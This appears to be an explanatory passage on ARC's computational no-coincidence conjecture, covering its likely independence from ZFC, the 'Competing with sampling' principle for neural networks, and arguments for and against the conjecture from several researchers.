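The Alignment Research Center expects the conjecture, if true, to be independent of ZFC (neither provable nor refutable from the standard axioms). To see why, suppose we fix a verifier V and a polynomial limit on the length of its certificates. For any single circuit, a computer with unlimited time can determine whether the circuit has property P and try every certificate within the limit. For any *n*, it can also count the random circuits that V accepts. A finite computation can therefore show that V fails if it does, but a working V has to pass infinitely many checks, and there may be no proof that it always will.

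Goldbach's conjecture has the same form, since a single even number could refute it. For circuits, the counterexample could be a large circuit that has property P purely by luck, leaving V nothing to detect. By the random-permutation estimate, such a circuit is extremely unlikely to exist, but the estimate isn't a proof.

The averaged conjecture is only that some verifier works, so the failure of one verifier wouldn't refute it. ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier V that probably satisfies the conjecture. Our confidence that V works would then be based on a heuristic argument and the absence of counterexamples, like our confidence that π is normal.

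If ARC is right about independence, nobody can prove from the standard axioms both that the conjecture implies NP = coNP and that NP ≠ coNP, because together these would refute the conjecture. So anyone who shares ARC's expectation and hopes for a proof of NP ≠ coNP should expect the search for a collapse argument to fail.

### Who believes the conjecture, and why

No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Opinions still rest on intuition and a small amount of evidence.

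Hilton and Neyman, who believe the conjecture but not NP = coNP, rely mainly on how unlikely property P is to arise by chance, and experiments with small circuits by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) fit their view. ARC's research has since moved to a related principle, introduced in its paper *Competing with sampling*. The principle is that every neural network has an explanation, with length at most proportional to the network's size, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. ARC also believes that if a network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for this.

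Like the 1% allowance, the newer principle tolerates some error. It limits the squared error to ε² times the variance of the output, where 1/ε² is the number of samples whose accuracy the estimate has to match. For a network that always outputs 1, the variance is zero, so the estimate has to be exactly 1. If another network with 100 input bits outputs 0 on a single input and 1 on all the others, the variance is about $2^{-100}$, and an estimate of 1 has a squared error of $2^{-200}$. This is within the limit for any number of samples up to $2^{100}$. The algorithm may therefore give the same answer for both networks, so we can't use it to certify that no input produces 0.

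In a late 2025 talk on theory and AI alignment, Aaronson discusses a network with 2*n* input bits and *n* outputs. The task is to certify that every input makes at least one output positive, with certificates that fail for networks with random weights. Because there are 2*n* input bits, a random network should have about $2^n$ inputs on which no output is positive. This avoids the problem in Dunbar and Aaronson's version, where the expected number of such inputs was 1.

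He is sceptical because of inscrutable networks, though he has no example of one. He likes the question because we would learn something from either answer about how far we can hope to understand a network from its weights. The experiments with small circuits are some evidence against his view, since they test typical circuits with property P, but neural networks may behave differently.

De Bona's case for doubt is the amplification argument in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which is only as strong as Reduction-Regularity.

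A commenter on ARC's post thought the general no-coincidence principle was almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time and then break. For example, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes below *x* for every *x* that anyone has tested, but is known to underestimate it for some *x* below $10^{317}$. Also, by Gödel's speed-up theorem, some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter thought it would be an enormous coincidence if these two things never occurred together.

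Hilton replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and that V doesn't have to treat its certificate as one. He pointed to an essay by John Conway, who calls a statement "probvious" if there is a convincing heuristic argument for it. The commenter objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel sentences. He also thought that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true", and that mathematicians avoid them by having good taste.

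Hilton answered by measuring the complexity of the statement instead of relying on taste. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be, and none of them needs a reason. A truth that takes *k* bits to state needs a reason only if its chance of being true was much less than 1 in 2^*k*. Property P easily meets this condition by *n* = 20, but most arbitrary truths of the kind the commenter described don't.

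The speed-up theorem also becomes too weak when we translate it into circuits. Gödel's method uses sentences such as "this sentence has no proof shorter than a googol ($10^{100}$) symbols". If the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true and they prove it, but every proof is at least that long. The sentence is short because it can name a googol in a few symbols. A circuit that checks candidate proofs of that length, however, needs at least a googol input wires, and the conjecture allows certificates polynomially longer than the circuit. Gödel's argument guarantees only that the proof's length is about the circuit's size, so it doesn't produce circuits whose certificates must be longer than any polynomial in that size.
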